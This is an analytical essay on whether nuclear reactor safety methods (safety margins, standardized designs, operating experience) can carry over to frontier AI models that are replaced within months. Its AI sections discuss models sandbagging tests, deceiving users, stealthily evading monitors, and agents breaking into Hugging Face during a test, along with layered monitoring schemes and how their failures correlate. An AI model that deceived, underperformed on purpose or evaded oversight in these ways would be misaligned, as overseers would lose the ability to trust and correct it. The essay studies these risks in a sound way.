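# Standardized Reactors, Reactor-Years of Experience and the Rapid Replacement of AI Models

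## What the comparison between reactors and AI models claims

Nuclear power reactors stay in service for decades, while the companies that develop leading AI models replace them within months. This matters because people who worry about AI accidents often look to nuclear power as a dangerous technology that engineers made reliable, and engineers did much of that work by watching the same machines run for a long time. The comparison covers only civil reactors, which make electricity, because nuclear weapons and arms races raise different questions.

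The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses new reactors for up to 40 years and can renew those licences for 20 years at a time. Almost every American plant now has a renewed licence allowing up to 60 years of operation, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Subsequent License Renewal*, and the agency reviews applications to extend this to 80. The original 40-year term was based on economic and antitrust considerations, not technological limits. Neither the law nor the regulations limit the number of renewals, according to the NRC's *Subsequent License Renewal Background*. When the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) updated its reactor database in July 2026, 207 of the world's 417 operating reactors were at least 40 years old.

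By contrast, Anthropic, one of the leading AI developers, replaces its models within months. According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, it gave a restricted group of users a model called Claude Mythos Preview in early April 2026. Anthropic released two successors, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, in June and replaced those within about three months.

### How a power reactor works, and how it fails

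A reactor makes heat by fission, the splitting of heavy atoms, and the heat makes steam that turns a turbine. The fuel is uranium in small ceramic pellets, stacked inside sealed metal tubes called fuel rods. More than 200 rods typically form one fuel assembly, and a couple of hundred assemblies form the core, according to *NUCLEAR 101* (2025), a primer from the US Office of Nuclear Energy. The water around the rods carries the heat away. It also slows the neutrons released by fission, which keeps the chain reaction going. Operators push control rods into the core to slow the reaction and pull them out to speed it up.

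A nuclear reactor keeps producing heat after the fission reaction stops, because fission leaves behind radioactive fragments that go on decaying whatever the operators do. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Decay Heat* (1992), a chapter from a training handbook, puts this decay heat at roughly 7 percent of the reactor's earlier power at the moment of shutdown, about 2 percent an hour later and 1 percent after a day. For a reactor running at 1,000 megawatts, that means 70 megawatts, then 20, then 10. The heat falls quickly at first and then more slowly because the core holds hundreds of radioactive substances, and the short-lived ones decay first. The remaining heat is still significant weeks or months later. A coal plant has little heat left once the fire is out, but a reactor needs working cooling long after it has stopped producing power. If the cooling fails, the fuel can heat up until it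 melts.

Something close to this happened at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania on March 28, 1979. The NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* gives the sequence of events. Pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped, and the reactor shut down automatically, as designed. A relief valve opened to lower the pressure and then stuck open, but the control room instruments indicated that it had closed. Cooling water escaped through the valve as steam. The plant had no instrument for the water level around the core, so the operators relied on the level in a neighbouring tank, concluded that there was plenty of water, and cut back the emergency supply. Although the chain reaction had stopped, hours of decay heat caused the core to overheat and partly melt. The radioactive releases were small and had no detectable health effects.

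Core damage, the accident that reactor safety analysis mainly tries to prevent, is overheating that melts or badly damages a reactor's fuel. Core damage begins before anything melts. The NRC's *Glossary of Risk-Related Terms in Support of Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* defines its onset as the point at which harm to the core could lead to a release that affects public health unless it is stopped at once. Engineers often define this point by a temperature, such as 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit (about 1,200 degrees Celsius) at the hottest part of the metal tubing around the fuel. They can then estimate how likely a plant is to reach that point, given its design and how its owner runs it. The NRC's *Core damage frequency* defines this estimate.

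The nuclear industry counts its experience in reactor-years, each equal to one reactor operating for one year. In January 2026 the IAEA put the world total at 20,551, with 415 reactors in operation. Today's fleet would need about fifty years to accumulate that total. The figure combines reactors of many designs, including the units at Chornobyl and Fukushima Daiichi, so nobody has that much experience with any single design. Even within the nuclear industry, it is fair to ask how much a year of operating one design helps the operator of another.

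### How developers train, test and release a language model

A large language model is the kind of AI system behind today's chatbots and software agents. Its developer first trains it to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous body of text. *From Model Training to Model Raising* (Aydin, Cyron and colleagues, 2025) describes the result as a very powerful auto-complete tool and holds that the model picks up the great majority of its reasoning patterns at this stage. Nobody specifies those patterns in advance the way an engineer specifies a pump.

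Post-training then shapes how the model behaves and pursues tasks. It turns the text predictor into something that can hold a conversation, reinforces behavior the developer wants and suppresses behavior it does not. In one common method, people compare the model's answers, and the developer trains the model towards the ones they prefer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) attributes a growing share of recent gains in capability to techniques applied after the initial training. A developer can therefore change a model a good deal without repeating the first and largest stage. A new model generation is a new model trained to replace an earlier one, usually with new data, more computation or new training methods.

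Before releasing a model, the developer runs pre-deployment evaluations, which test what the model can do and how it behaves, and often publishes the results in a document called a system card. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated July 24, presents the model as an upgrade to Claude Opus 4.8, with gains in coding, computer use and long pieces of office work. Part of the safety case for Opus 5 relies on Anthropic's earlier judgment that another model, Claude Fable 5, posed very low alignment risk (the risk that a model acts on aims its developers did not intend). Opus 5 was no more capable overall than Fable 5, and the tests on Opus 5 found no new alignment properties of concern.

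This is a small example of using experience with one model as evidence about another, but the baseline estimate soon changed. In the system card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low rather than very low, citing greater uncertainty after disclosures of incidents in which models had misbehaved during cybersecurity evaluations. The change is modest, and a company should revise its estimate when new evidence comes in. Still, an argument that the new model is about as safe as the old one cannot be more reliable than the estimate for the old one.

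Corrections also pass from one model to the next. Before releasing Fable 5, Anthropic found that some of the model's responses to users talking about suicide and self-harm had got worse. It largely dealt with the problem by changing the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before every conversation, and left the deeper repair to the training of future models. A reactor owner who finds a bad valve usually has to fix it in that plant, whereas an AI developer can patch the current model without retraining it and put the real fix into its replacement, along with many other changes.

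Tests before release and experience in use can each partly make up for a lack of the other. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that reliable safety testing before release has become harder. The companion report to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that pre-deployment testing alone is a poor guide to how agents, systems that plan and carry out many steps with little supervision, will behave once they are running. This makes operating experience more important, but a short-lived model has little time to accumulate it.

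### What others have taken from nuclear history

Comparisons between AI and nuclear technology are common, but most do not compare AI models with reactors. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and grouped them by the problem they address. One group studies the first years of atomic technology and the early attempts to control it. Another studies deterrence and rivalry between states, and a third looks for models for international institutions, very often the IAEA. The fourth, which Hatz describes as relatively new, studies safety regulation within a country and is the only one that deals mainly with industries such as nuclear power and aviation.

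The works in that group mostly borrow institutions. Akash Wasil and colleagues want developers to show that certain risks stay below thresholds fixed in advance, as nuclear operators must. Gabriel Weil's field, liability law, appears there too,

 through a study by Trout of the rules that make nuclear operators answer for accidents and carry insurance against them. Ortega draws on the reporting systems of nuclear power and aviation to suggest how AI companies might record accidents and near misses, and recommends that they settle beforehand which events count. Hatz finds this literature rather optimistic about adapting proven frameworks. An oversight agency or a liability rule can outlast any particular model, so rapid replacement threatens it less than it threatens knowledge of how one particular design behaves. Incident reports sit somewhere in between, since a report on a retired model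 is useful only if its successor shares the fault.

Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, explicitly compare a misaligned AI system taking control to a reactor meltdown, rather than drawing on the nuclear arms race. Critics had objected that nuclear weapons involve centralized control and clear physical constraints that AI lacks. Kierans and colleagues answer that civil nuclear power is a closer match because it is a useful technology that can cause catastrophic harm by accident.

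Many scholars think nuclear technology and AI are too different to compare, because AI is software with uses across the whole economy, private companies lead its development, and it changes fast. Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even when the two fields are not closely alike, and that we can learn from why a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI. The argument from rapid replacement is one such cautionary lesson.

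### The argument and its critics

The argument has four steps.

1. Reactors became reliable largely through conservative safety margins, repeated designs and shared operating experience.
2. Each of these needs a design that stays the same long enough for people to learn from it.
3. Leading AI models do not stay the same that long.
4. So AI developers cannot count on reliability arriving by that path.

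A safety margin is the distance between the worst condition a system is expected to meet and the condition at which it fails, so an engineer cannot tell how large the margin is without knowing where the system fails. Repeating a design helps because lessons from one unit apply to the others, but only if the units are alike. Operating experience, the record of faults and near misses in use, is evidence about the machine that produced it. These points support step 2. The conclusion leaves open that AI could become reliable in some other way, and it does not imply that current models are unsafe.

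Someone who denies step 1 attributes reactor safety mainly to something other than operating experience. In Aydin and colleagues' history, engineers first added devices to control the inherent weaknesses of early reactors, then learned from disasters such as Chernobyl to look for inherently safe designs. If better design accounts for most of the improvement in safety, AI developers could try to copy it without waiting for decades of operation. But the engineers in this history learned from accidents, so experience still mattered. Kierans and colleagues put more weight on governance. They cite research on Japan before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, which found that formal compliance had coexisted with "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge. This suggests that a long operating record is of limited use to an organization that ignores what it shows.

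One objection to step 2 is that lessons can survive a change of design. After Three Mile Island, the NRC and the industry overhauled operator training, emergency drills and inspection across American plants, and much of this carried over to reactors very different from the one that melted. AI developers likewise keep their staff, tests and records when they retire a model. "Long enough" is also ambiguous, because it could refer to the amount of use or to elapsed time. A popular model runs as a great many identical copies at once, so it may get more use in a month than a small fleet of machines gets in years. Whether that helps depends on whether the feared failures appear with heavy use or only with time and changing circumstances.

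The critic of step 3 says that successive models are revisions of one design. Developers speak of upgrades, and a new model may share much of its predecessor's data and training methods. Reactors also change over time, and an owner who wants to renew a licence has to manage the ageing of parts designed for 40 years of use. On this view, we learn little from a model's release date. We would need to know how much changed and whether the change affected anything important to safety, which is harder to establish for a trained model than for a pump.

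Other critics accept all four steps but doubt that they matter much. They argue that rapid replacement is a way of learning, because developers can release a model, watch what goes wrong and correct it quickly. This reply depends on someone still being able to make the correction after a failure, which people who fear a single irreversible accident deny. For less drastic failures, the disagreement is mostly about steps 2 and 3, namely how much successive models have in common and whether what they share includes the causes of their failures.

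## Safety margins: what engineers need to know before they can set one

Engineers often use a temperature limit of 2,200 °F for the metal tubing around the fuel to mark the onset of core damage. The limit comes from an American regulation that followed a public hearing in 1973. It is a good worked example of a safety margin because the hearing left a detailed record of how the regulators chose it. The people at the hearing also apparently missed a gap in the margin.

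The regulation deals with loss-of-coolant accidents, in which a pipe breaks and the water around the fuel escapes. Decay heat warms the fuel until emergency pumps refill the core. The fuel is held in tubes, called cladding, made of a zirconium alloy that reacts with steam when hot. Oxygen enters the metal and makes it brittle at temperatures well below its melting point. When the emergency water suddenly cools the tubes, the strain can shatter brittle ones. If enough tubes shatter, the core may lose the shape that lets water flow through it, and the fuel can melt even though the pumps are working.

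### How regulators arrived at 2,200 °F

The regulators wanted a core that would keep its shape. Nobody can measure that in advance, so they needed substitutes they could test or calculate. Laboratories could test ductility, the ability of metal to bend without breaking, and analysts could calculate temperature and oxidation for an accident that had never happened.

Next they had to find out where failure begins. In *The History of LOCA Embrittlement Criteria*, Hache and Chung (2001) used the hearing records to trace the limits mainly to experiments by Hobson of Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Hobson heated cladding tubes in steam, dropped them into water, cut them into short rings and crushed the rings, some slowly and some with a sudden blow. He then fitted the broken pieces back together to see whether the metal had bent at all before it broke. For tubes heated to no more than 2,200 °F,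 the thickness of the sound metal left in the wall was a good guide to how brittle the ring would be. At 2,400 °F, rings with about as much sound metal left were far more brittle, because the metal can dissolve more oxygen at the higher temperature.

The US Atomic Energy Commission, which regulated reactors before the NRC, therefore set the temperature limit at 2,200 °F. This limit is roughly the highest temperature at which the regulators understood how the metal fails, rather than the failure point minus a margin.

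They also limited oxidation to 17 percent of the wall's thickness. At roughly the temperature of the water refilling the core, Hobson's rings lost their ductility once oxide and oxygen-hardened metal made up about 44 percent of the wall. The staff converted this into 17 percent oxidation with the Baker-Just equation, a deliberately pessimistic formula for how fast steam oxidizes zirconium. Other experiments gave similar results. In six tests that heated tubes and then quenched them, one tube broke at about 19 percent oxidation, only slightly above the limit, and another at about 30. The other four survived, including one at 21 percent, which was more oxidized than the first tube that broke.

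The commissioners found the quench tests encouraging but would not license reactors on that evidence, because nobody could anticipate every force on a fuel rod in a real accident. They asked for tubes that stay ductile, a stricter requirement than surviving a quench. Japanese tests in the early 1980s supported this caution. Researchers repeated the quench with the tubes held at both ends, as neighbouring parts might hold them in a reactor. Free tubes had survived well past the 17 percent limit. Holding the tubes greatly reduced that margin, although the limit was still adequate.

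The last step is to calculate what would happen if a pipe in the cooling system broke. *Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems for light-water nuclear power reactors* (10 CFR 50.46, published online in the government's eCFR) requires a plant's owner to analyse breaks of many sizes and in many places, up to a complete break of the largest pipe, and to show that the worst case stays under the limits. At the Palo Verde plant in Arizona, for example, the analysis gave a peak temperature of 2,110 °F, 90 degrees below the limit.

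The safety margin did not account for hydrogen. Around 1980, researchers at Argonne National Laboratory tested tubes that had swollen and burst, as tubes may in a real accident, and found that the metal near the opening had absorbed a lot of hydrogen. Hache and Chung report that cladding with more than about 700 parts per million of hydrogen could become brittle with less than 17 percent oxidation. Fuel that spends a long time in a reactor can also absorb that much hydrogen in normal operation. Hobson's rings had absorbed very little, so the 1973 limit was too high for some tubes in use, even though it was sound for those in the experiment.

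The correction has been slow. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (2011) noted that the criteria still rested mainly on data from the 1970s. The NRC's *Performance-Based Emergency Core Cooling Systems Cladding Acceptance Criteria* (2014) proposed new limits that reflected the newly found ways in which cladding turns brittle. In *Draft Final Rule*, McCree (2016), writing for the agency's staff, asked the commissioners to adopt them. The rules in force in July 2026 still had the old limits. Mark Edward Leyse has also disputed the NRC's reading of the experiments. He filed two petitions arguing from tests on whole bundles of rods that parts of the rules needed changing, but the agency turned them down in *Calculated Maximum Fuel Element Cladding Temperature*.

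This kind of margin is set for particular materials. The rule covers fuel with Zircaloy or ZIRLO cladding, and when manufacturers introduced new alloys, Hache and Chung wrote that researchers did not yet understand well how these would behave in the same accident. Engineers knew which tests to run on the new cladding from decades of experience with the old one, but they still had to run them.

### Pessimistic and realistic calculation

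An owner can do the accident calculation in two ways. The older one follows Appendix K of the regulations and is pessimistic by design. The analyst picks the point in the fuel's life that gives the hottest cladding, the power distribution that gives the worst outcome, and similarly pessimistic assumptions throughout. Nobody knows exactly how much margin these assumptions add, but they are known to overstate the severity of the accident.

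Since 1988, plant owners have been allowed to use a realistic, or best-estimate, calculation instead of following Appendix K. The analyst models the accident as accurately as possible, compares the model with experiments, estimates how large its errors could be, and shows that the plant would very probably stay under the limits even with those errors. Suppose the realistic answer is 1,700 °F and the errors are very unlikely to add more than 250 degrees. The analyst then compares 1,950 °F with the limit, whereas Appendix K might give 2,100 °F for the same plant. The plant is equally safe under either method, but the realistic analyst knows more about it. The realistic method needs more evidence, because without experiments to check the model, the analyst could only guess at the 250 degrees.

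Hache and Chung point out that the 17 percent limit only makes sense when oxidation is calculated with the Baker-Just equation. A more accurate equation predicts less oxidation in the same accident, so an analyst who uses it but keeps the 17 percent limit loses part of the safety margin, perhaps without noticing. If the regulators had used the more accurate equation in 1973, they would have set a lower limit.

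Better data can also let an owner use up margin on purpose. Appendix K normally has the analyst assume that the reactor was running 2 percent above its licensed power when the pipe broke, because the instruments that measure power are imperfect. The current text in the eCFR permits a smaller allowance if the owner demonstrates that it covers the instruments' real error. If better flow meters cut that error to half a percent, a reactor licensed for 1,000 megawatts and analyzed at 1,020 could run at about 1,015, and the calculated accident would still start from 1,020. The regulator can agree to the higher power because the instrument error that the 2 percent was meant to cover has been measured.

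### Capability thresholds and buffers

The cladding example suggests that a margin presupposes three things.

1. There is a variable that someone can measure.
2. Someone knows, from experiment, the value of that variable at which failure begins.
3. There is a tested model that predicts the variable in conditions nobody can try out for real.

AI developers have something like the first two for a model's capabilities. They measure these with pre-deployment evaluations and compare the results with capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a model could cause severe harm unless the developer adds safeguards. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, compared the safety policies of 12 developers and found that most set such thresholds.

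AI companies set their safety thresholds mostly in words. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on July 8 sets one threshold at the point where a model could significantly help people with a basic technical education make chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. A second is the point where models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or where AI dramatically speeds up AI progress, which the company defines as doubling its rate. Anthropic has revised this second threshold more than once this year and says it has been hard to turn into something that can be checked. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, has "critical" levels for severe harm and, since April, lower "tracked" levels for harm that is significant but not severe. OpenAI's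 *Frontier Governance Framework* sorts models into tiers of risk. It defines severe harm as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident, but it doesn't put a number on the ability a model would need to contribute to that harm.

Hobson could crush a ring and see it break, but a developer cannot hand a model to a few hundred novices and count how many of them build a weapon. The developer instead tests proxies, such as expert questions and simulated tasks, and judges how well the results predict the real outcome. Hacking is easier to test because a model can attack real software in a closed environment, where testers can see whether it crosses a threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, 2026, concluded that the company's Astra model had reached the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. This means that, with the right tools and access, the model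 can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

Engineers also want some distance, which AI developers call a buffer, between the point where they act and the point where things fail. Anthropic's original 2023 policy set the buffer at six times the scale of training, meaning roughly that tests were supposed to give warning while a model was still that far short of a threshold. The company dropped the number in October 2024. In its log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) admits that in one domain it had not designed its tests to establish the buffer, and that its techniques could not predict one with confidence. It had relied on observation and rough predictions instead. It thought the risk minimal because abilities were then improving fairly smoothly with scale, but added that numerical predictions might become necessary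 later. Anthropic lacked the third item on the list, a tested model of what lies between today's system and the failure point.

Google still has a buffer but doesn't put a number on it. It sets "alert thresholds", which are meant to trigger if a model might reach a critical level before the next full assessment, and says it may test more often or move these thresholds if progress speeds up. The size of the buffer therefore depends on a forecast of how fast models will improve. Google may also reset the alert after a model triggers it, if staff judge that the critical level is still distant and the risk acceptable. There can be good reasons to do this, as there were for replacing the 2 percent allowance on reactor power, but a reactor's owner has to convince a regulator before making such a change. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of the document in the Frontier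 Risk newsletter, welcomes the new tracked levels and criticizes the continued reliance on internal judgment.

OpenAI uses "safety margins" in yet another sense. As an example, it says it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had. This resembles Appendix K, where the analyst resolves doubt in the unfavourable direction. The rule is sensible, but it does not show how far a model is from the threshold. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI says it determined on August 7 that Astra might have critical cyber abilities. No more than 25 days later, it judged that the model did have them. The early warning led OpenAI to extend its monitoring of Astra and was part of the reason it slowed the scaling of its models, but Astra may already have crossed the threshold when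 OpenAI made these changes.

A limit also needs a consequence for exceeding it. A reactor owner whose corrected calculation comes out above the limit must propose immediate steps to comply. Anthropic's first policy similarly committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts. Since the rewrite of February 2026, Anthropic has presented the strictest safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and says it cannot commit to following them alone. It still commits to delay in narrower circumstances, such as when it has a highly capable model and a clear lead over its competitors.

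### Why a test score may understate ability

An engineer can estimate how far a thermometer might read too high or too low, but tests of a model's dangerous abilities mostly err by underestimating them. Completing a task shows that the model can do it, while failing may only mean that the tester asked badly. OpenAI treats the result of a one-time attempt to draw out a model's abilities as a lower bound, because better tools and techniques may get more out of the same model later.

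Repeated attempts alone can greatly raise the chance of getting a model to complete a harmful task. If a model succeeds in one attempt out of ten, and the attempts are independent, someone who makes 20 attempts and can recognize a success has about an 88 percent chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of getting at least one. A tester who tries once will most likely record a failure. Anthropic found that some of its own early tests had left out basic techniques, including taking the best of several attempts and letting the model reason in writing before it answers, though it considered the risk of a serious underestimate low.

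A model might also perform below its ability in a test. OpenAI's lowest tier for loss of control already includes models that can tell they are being tested, if prompted, and may subtly underperform when instructed to. Anthropic says it cannot guarantee that it will keep meeting its own recommendations on sabotage, because AI may become better at detecting and manipulating tests. Engineers who test reactor fuel cladding do not face this problem. Any safety margin based on test scores is subject to the testing difficulties that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes.

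A developer can define only a rough margin for capability, and that margin gets harder to defend as models approach the thresholds. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the company's threshold for automated AI research. It also said that confidently ruling out that a model had crossed the threshold was becoming harder and took more subjective judgment than it would like.

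### Disposition has no agreed failure point

Some of the worst outcomes depend more on a model's disposition, meaning what it tends to do, than on its capabilities. A model that could sabotage its developer's research but never would is safe in that respect, while a slightly weaker model that would try may not be.

Developers can measure something here too, such as how often a model deceives its user in a set of test scenarios. If a model deceives in 1 percent of scenarios and its predecessor did so in 2 percent, it has improved on that test. But nobody knows at what rate a catastrophe becomes likely, or whether such a rate exists. The measured rate depends on which scenarios the tester chose, and one rare act in the wrong place could matter more than a thousand small lies. Developers also have no tested method for predicting a large deception in use from small ones in a test, as reactor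 engineers have for calculating cladding temperature after a pipe breaks.

A safety margin requires a quantity that engineers can watch approach a known bad value while there is still time to act. In a reactor, they can calculate how fast steam reacts with zirconium. For an AI model, failure could be defined as any serious unauthorized act, but that definition provides no warning beforehand. No one can currently calculate whether a model's disposition gets worse gradually or appears sound until an unusual situation comes up.

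The frameworks mostly deal with this by relying on limits to what models can do. Google's tracked level for misalignment concerns whether a model has enough stealth and awareness of its situation that the company can no longer rule out its undermining human control. OpenAI's tiers for loss of control describe a model's autonomy and its ability to deceive and evade monitoring. The company calls these tiers exploratory, except for those about AI improving itself. Anthropic says that the argument against sabotage may at first rest heavily on what models cannot do. This is reasonable as long as a model cannot get past basic oversight, because the developer does not yet need to prove that the model is well-behaved. Once it can, Google considers evidence about the model's propensities along with its safeguards, and Anthropic expects to need such evidence too. The developer is then relying on the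 model's propensities, for which it has no safety margin.

### Layers of safeguards in place of a margin

AI developers have a good answer to some of this, which is that nuclear reactors have always relied on other barriers as well as the fuel cladding. At Three Mile Island, fuel melted but little radioactive material escaped, because further barriers surrounded the core. If AI developers put enough barriers around a model, they may not need to know exactly where any one of them fails.

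OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* sets out such a scheme. The company contains models in isolated environments during research, tests their alignment, monitors them closely when its own staff use them, and adds protections against misuse and misalignment when it releases them. At the first sign of concern, software that inspects the model's internal activity passes the case to more powerful automated investigators. For the most serious alerts, OpenAI expects its staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm. The company can do all this without knowing the model's disposition, because it only needs to catch what the model does. Some critics of the industry want more safeguards of this kind. According to Japan Today's *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants*, the former OpenAI employee David Robinson has argued that AI companies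 must copy the layered safeguards of aviation or nuclear power.

How much protection the layers add depends on whether they fail independently. Suppose each of three layers misses one harmful action in ten. If their failures are independent, one action in a thousand gets past all three. But if an action that gets past the first layer has an even chance of getting past each of the others, perhaps because the model is good at disguising it, one in forty gets through, 25 times as many. Testers can measure each layer's miss rate by planting harmful actions and counting how many it catches, which gives the developer a variable to work with. Measuring how often the layers fail together is harder, and the tests would have to include actions by a model that is trying to evade the layers.

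There is some reason to expect barriers to fail together. In OpenAI's highest tier for loss of control, a model is stealthy enough that monitoring can no longer reliably detect whether it is evading human control. An increase in one ability could therefore weaken several barriers at once, so layered barriers do not replace capability thresholds. The barriers also have to be in place. Before OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test in July 2026, the company had focused its monitoring on the uses it considered riskiest and did not monitor every run in which models used tools. It has since widened the coverage, which uses roughly a fifth as much computing power as running the monitored models.

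To show that the layers are sufficient, a developer would need a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Google already adds one to its assessment when a model reaches a critical level. OpenAI, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, treats such cases as an aspiration and acknowledges that it is hard to make them as rigorous as those for nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each new level of AI capability. Reactor engineers have faced a similar problem with new cladding alloys, but those arrived far less often.

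## Building the same reactor many times: benefits, evidence and shared flaws

The early American nuclear industry ordered reactors far larger than any it had run and built nearly every plant to its own design. Its first reactor meant for long commercial operation, at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, started up in 1957 and could produce 60 megawatts of electricity. Three privately ordered plants of 175 to 265 megawatts followed between 1960 and 1962, according to Spinrad's *Scaling and Learning in Nuclear Energy* (1980). In 1963 a New Jersey utility ordered the 515-megawatt Oyster Creek plant, and within a few years other utilities were ordering plants twice that size.

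Walker and Wellock (2010), in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, call this practice "design by extrapolation". Designs grew from 500 to 800 to 1,000 megawatts during the late 1960s, while operating experience was limited to reactors of about 200 megawatts or less. By the time Oyster Creek began running in 1969, the Atomic Energy Commission had issued construction permits for 38 larger units, 28 of them between 800 and 1,100 megawatts. The idea was not obviously reckless, because engineers had also been scaling up coal plants this way since the early 1950s, apparently with success. But by the late 1960s, the results were disappointing owners of both coal and nuclear plants. One executive complained that his huge new coal stations did not run like the old ones, as he had hoped they would.

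Large plants were expected to produce cheaper electricity. Spinrad gives the engineers' rule of thumb that a plant's cost depends on its surface area and its output on its volume, so total cost rises with output to the power of two-thirds. Doubling a plant's size therefore raises its cost by about 59 percent and lowers the cost per megawatt by about 21 percent. The rule fails above some size because very large plants take longer to build and repair and are harder to manage. An industry that keeps moving to larger plants also gets little practice at any one size.

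The rush strained the regulators, whose staff grew by about 50 percent between 1965 and 1970 while their licensing and inspection work grew by about 600 percent. In March 1973 the Atomic Energy Commission announced a limit on the size of new reactors, which its *Power Levels of Water-Cooled Nuclear Power Plants* (1973) put at 3,800 megawatts of heat. That produces roughly 1,300 megawatts of electricity, about the size of the largest plants utilities were then proposing. The limit was to last until the industry had enough experience with larger plants. In a revised guide that December, the Commission said it would not accept applications for anything bigger until at least January 1979, and would first review how the large plants had run. The first plants of about 1,100 megawatts were only starting up at the time, so the limit kept reactors from growing further but still let utilities build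 at a size nobody had operated for long.

The plants differed in almost everything else. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), an agency that advised the US Congress, reported in *Nuclear Powerplant Standardization* (1981) that all but a handful of the 72 plants then licensed to operate were custom-built. Four companies sold the nuclear part of a plant, about 12 engineering firms designed the rest, and each utility had its own preferences. Builders usually started work with the design about 15 percent complete, so new safety rules could change a plant halfway through construction. Duke Power wanted the two units at its Catawba site to match the two it was building at McGuire. The four units ended up similar but not identical, because environmental regulators required cooling towers at Catawba, the NRC asked for a different arrangement of the pipes that remove decay heat, and industry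 standards for pumps and valves changed in the meantime.

### How repetition helps

Designers and regulators have limited time, so they can examine each design more closely when there are fewer designs. Auxiliary feedwater systems illustrate the problem with having many. Such a system supplies water to the steam generators when the main pumps fail, and is one of the main ways to remove decay heat from a reactor that has just shut down. After the accident at Three Mile Island, the NRC estimated the reliability of 33 of these systems and found wide differences. Even plants with reactors from the same manufacturer had different numbers and types of pumps, and in one such group only one plant's system started automatically. Each weakness needed its own repair, which the NRC had to review separately.

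The NRC had the same trouble with the valves that seal the containment, the building around the reactor. At some plants, these valves could reopen by themselves when an operator reset the signal that had closed them. The NRC had to check every plant's design to find out which ones had the problem. According to OTA, this made the reviews slower and shallower.

Repetition also helps analysts estimate the risk of an accident. They work out which combinations of failures could damage the core and how likely each one is. The NRC sponsored such studies for six reactors, and the early results suggested that the most important combinations differed from plant to plant, so a careful analysis of one custom plant is a poor substitute for an analysis of another. With a standard design, analysts can do one thorough study and then check whether conditions at each site change the results.

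Lessons from operation also transfer more easily. When a valve fails at one plant, operators elsewhere need to know whether their plant uses the same valve for the same job. In a fleet of identical plants it usually does, but in a mixed fleet someone has to investigate and may miss the connection.

Training also benefits from repetition. Operators practise on simulators, which are replica control rooms connected to a computer that calculates how the plant would respond. Several identical plants can share one simulator, and its owner can add a real incident from one of them without adjusting for differences in design. But OTA pointed out that these gains depend on the utility's other plants. If those plants vary in design, adding one standard plant gives the utility another design to train people for.

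### The Navy, SNUPPS and France

The US Navy had the longest American experience with standardization. In 1981 it was operating 125 nuclear-powered ships. All its operators went to the same nuclear power school, and it kept control rooms, instruments and procedures as similar as practical. The reactors varied more, because submarines, cruisers and aircraft carriers need different amounts of power. Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the program, recommended more standardization to the commission investigating Three Mile Island, but said he was not asking for a single design.

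OTA thought the Navy's safety record probably owed at least as much to strong central control as to the similarity of its reactors. One organization approved the designs, trained the crews and still held the designers responsible once a reactor was running. The Navy's record is therefore better evidence for common training and firm management than for repeating the same hardware.

The closest civilian equivalent was the Standardized Nuclear Unit Power Plant System, or SNUPPS, a group of utilities that set out to build identical plants at different sites. The reactor building, control room and most other important buildings were the same at every site. The utilities bought nearly every part for them from the same supplier so that the plants could exchange parts. The NRC assigned one manager and one review team to the whole project. It asked about 150 questions for each SNUPPS unit, compared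 with an average of about 700 for a custom plant.

At 150 questions each, five identical units would draw 750 questions in total, only slightly more than one custom plant. This large saving therefore does not mean that the regulators examined the design five times as closely. OTA says that sharing the work allowed a deeper review, which may be true, but the number of questions is not enough to confirm it. An NRC study of other standard designs gives better evidence of closer scrutiny. It found that reviewing a standard design took up to 1,060 questions and 12.6 years of staff time, compared with 700 questions and 6.3 years for a custom plant. The regulators expected later plants using the same design to need much less. The SNUPPS utilities said that their plants would be safer than custom ones and cost about 10 percent less, but OTA found no hard data behind the safety claim. The plants were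 still under construction, so they had no operating record.

France took standardization much further. One national utility, EDF, engineered and operated the plants, and one company, Framatome, supplied the reactors, at first under licence from the American manufacturer Westinghouse. *The French Pressurized Water Reactor Program* (Grubler, 2012) lists 58 reactors in six series.

| Series | Typical size (megawatts) | Reactors | Years of construction | Average time to build (months) |
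|---|---|---|---|---|
| CP0 | 900 | 6 | 1971–1979 | 63 |
| CP1 | 900 | 18 | 1974–1985 | 65 |
| CP2 | 900 | 10 | 1976–1987 | 67 |
| P4 | 1,330 | 8 | 1977–1986 | 78 |
| P'4 | 1,300 | 12 | 1979–1993 | 90 |
| N4 | 1,500 | 4 | 1984–1999 | 126 |

The French reactors took 76 months to build on average, compared with 108 months in a large American sample. The French began building 1,330-megawatt reactors in 1977, two years before they completed the first series of 900-megawatt ones, so they did not wait for long experience with one size before starting on the next. But they kept building the smaller design for another ten years, which gave them 34 reactors of nearly the same kind to learn from.

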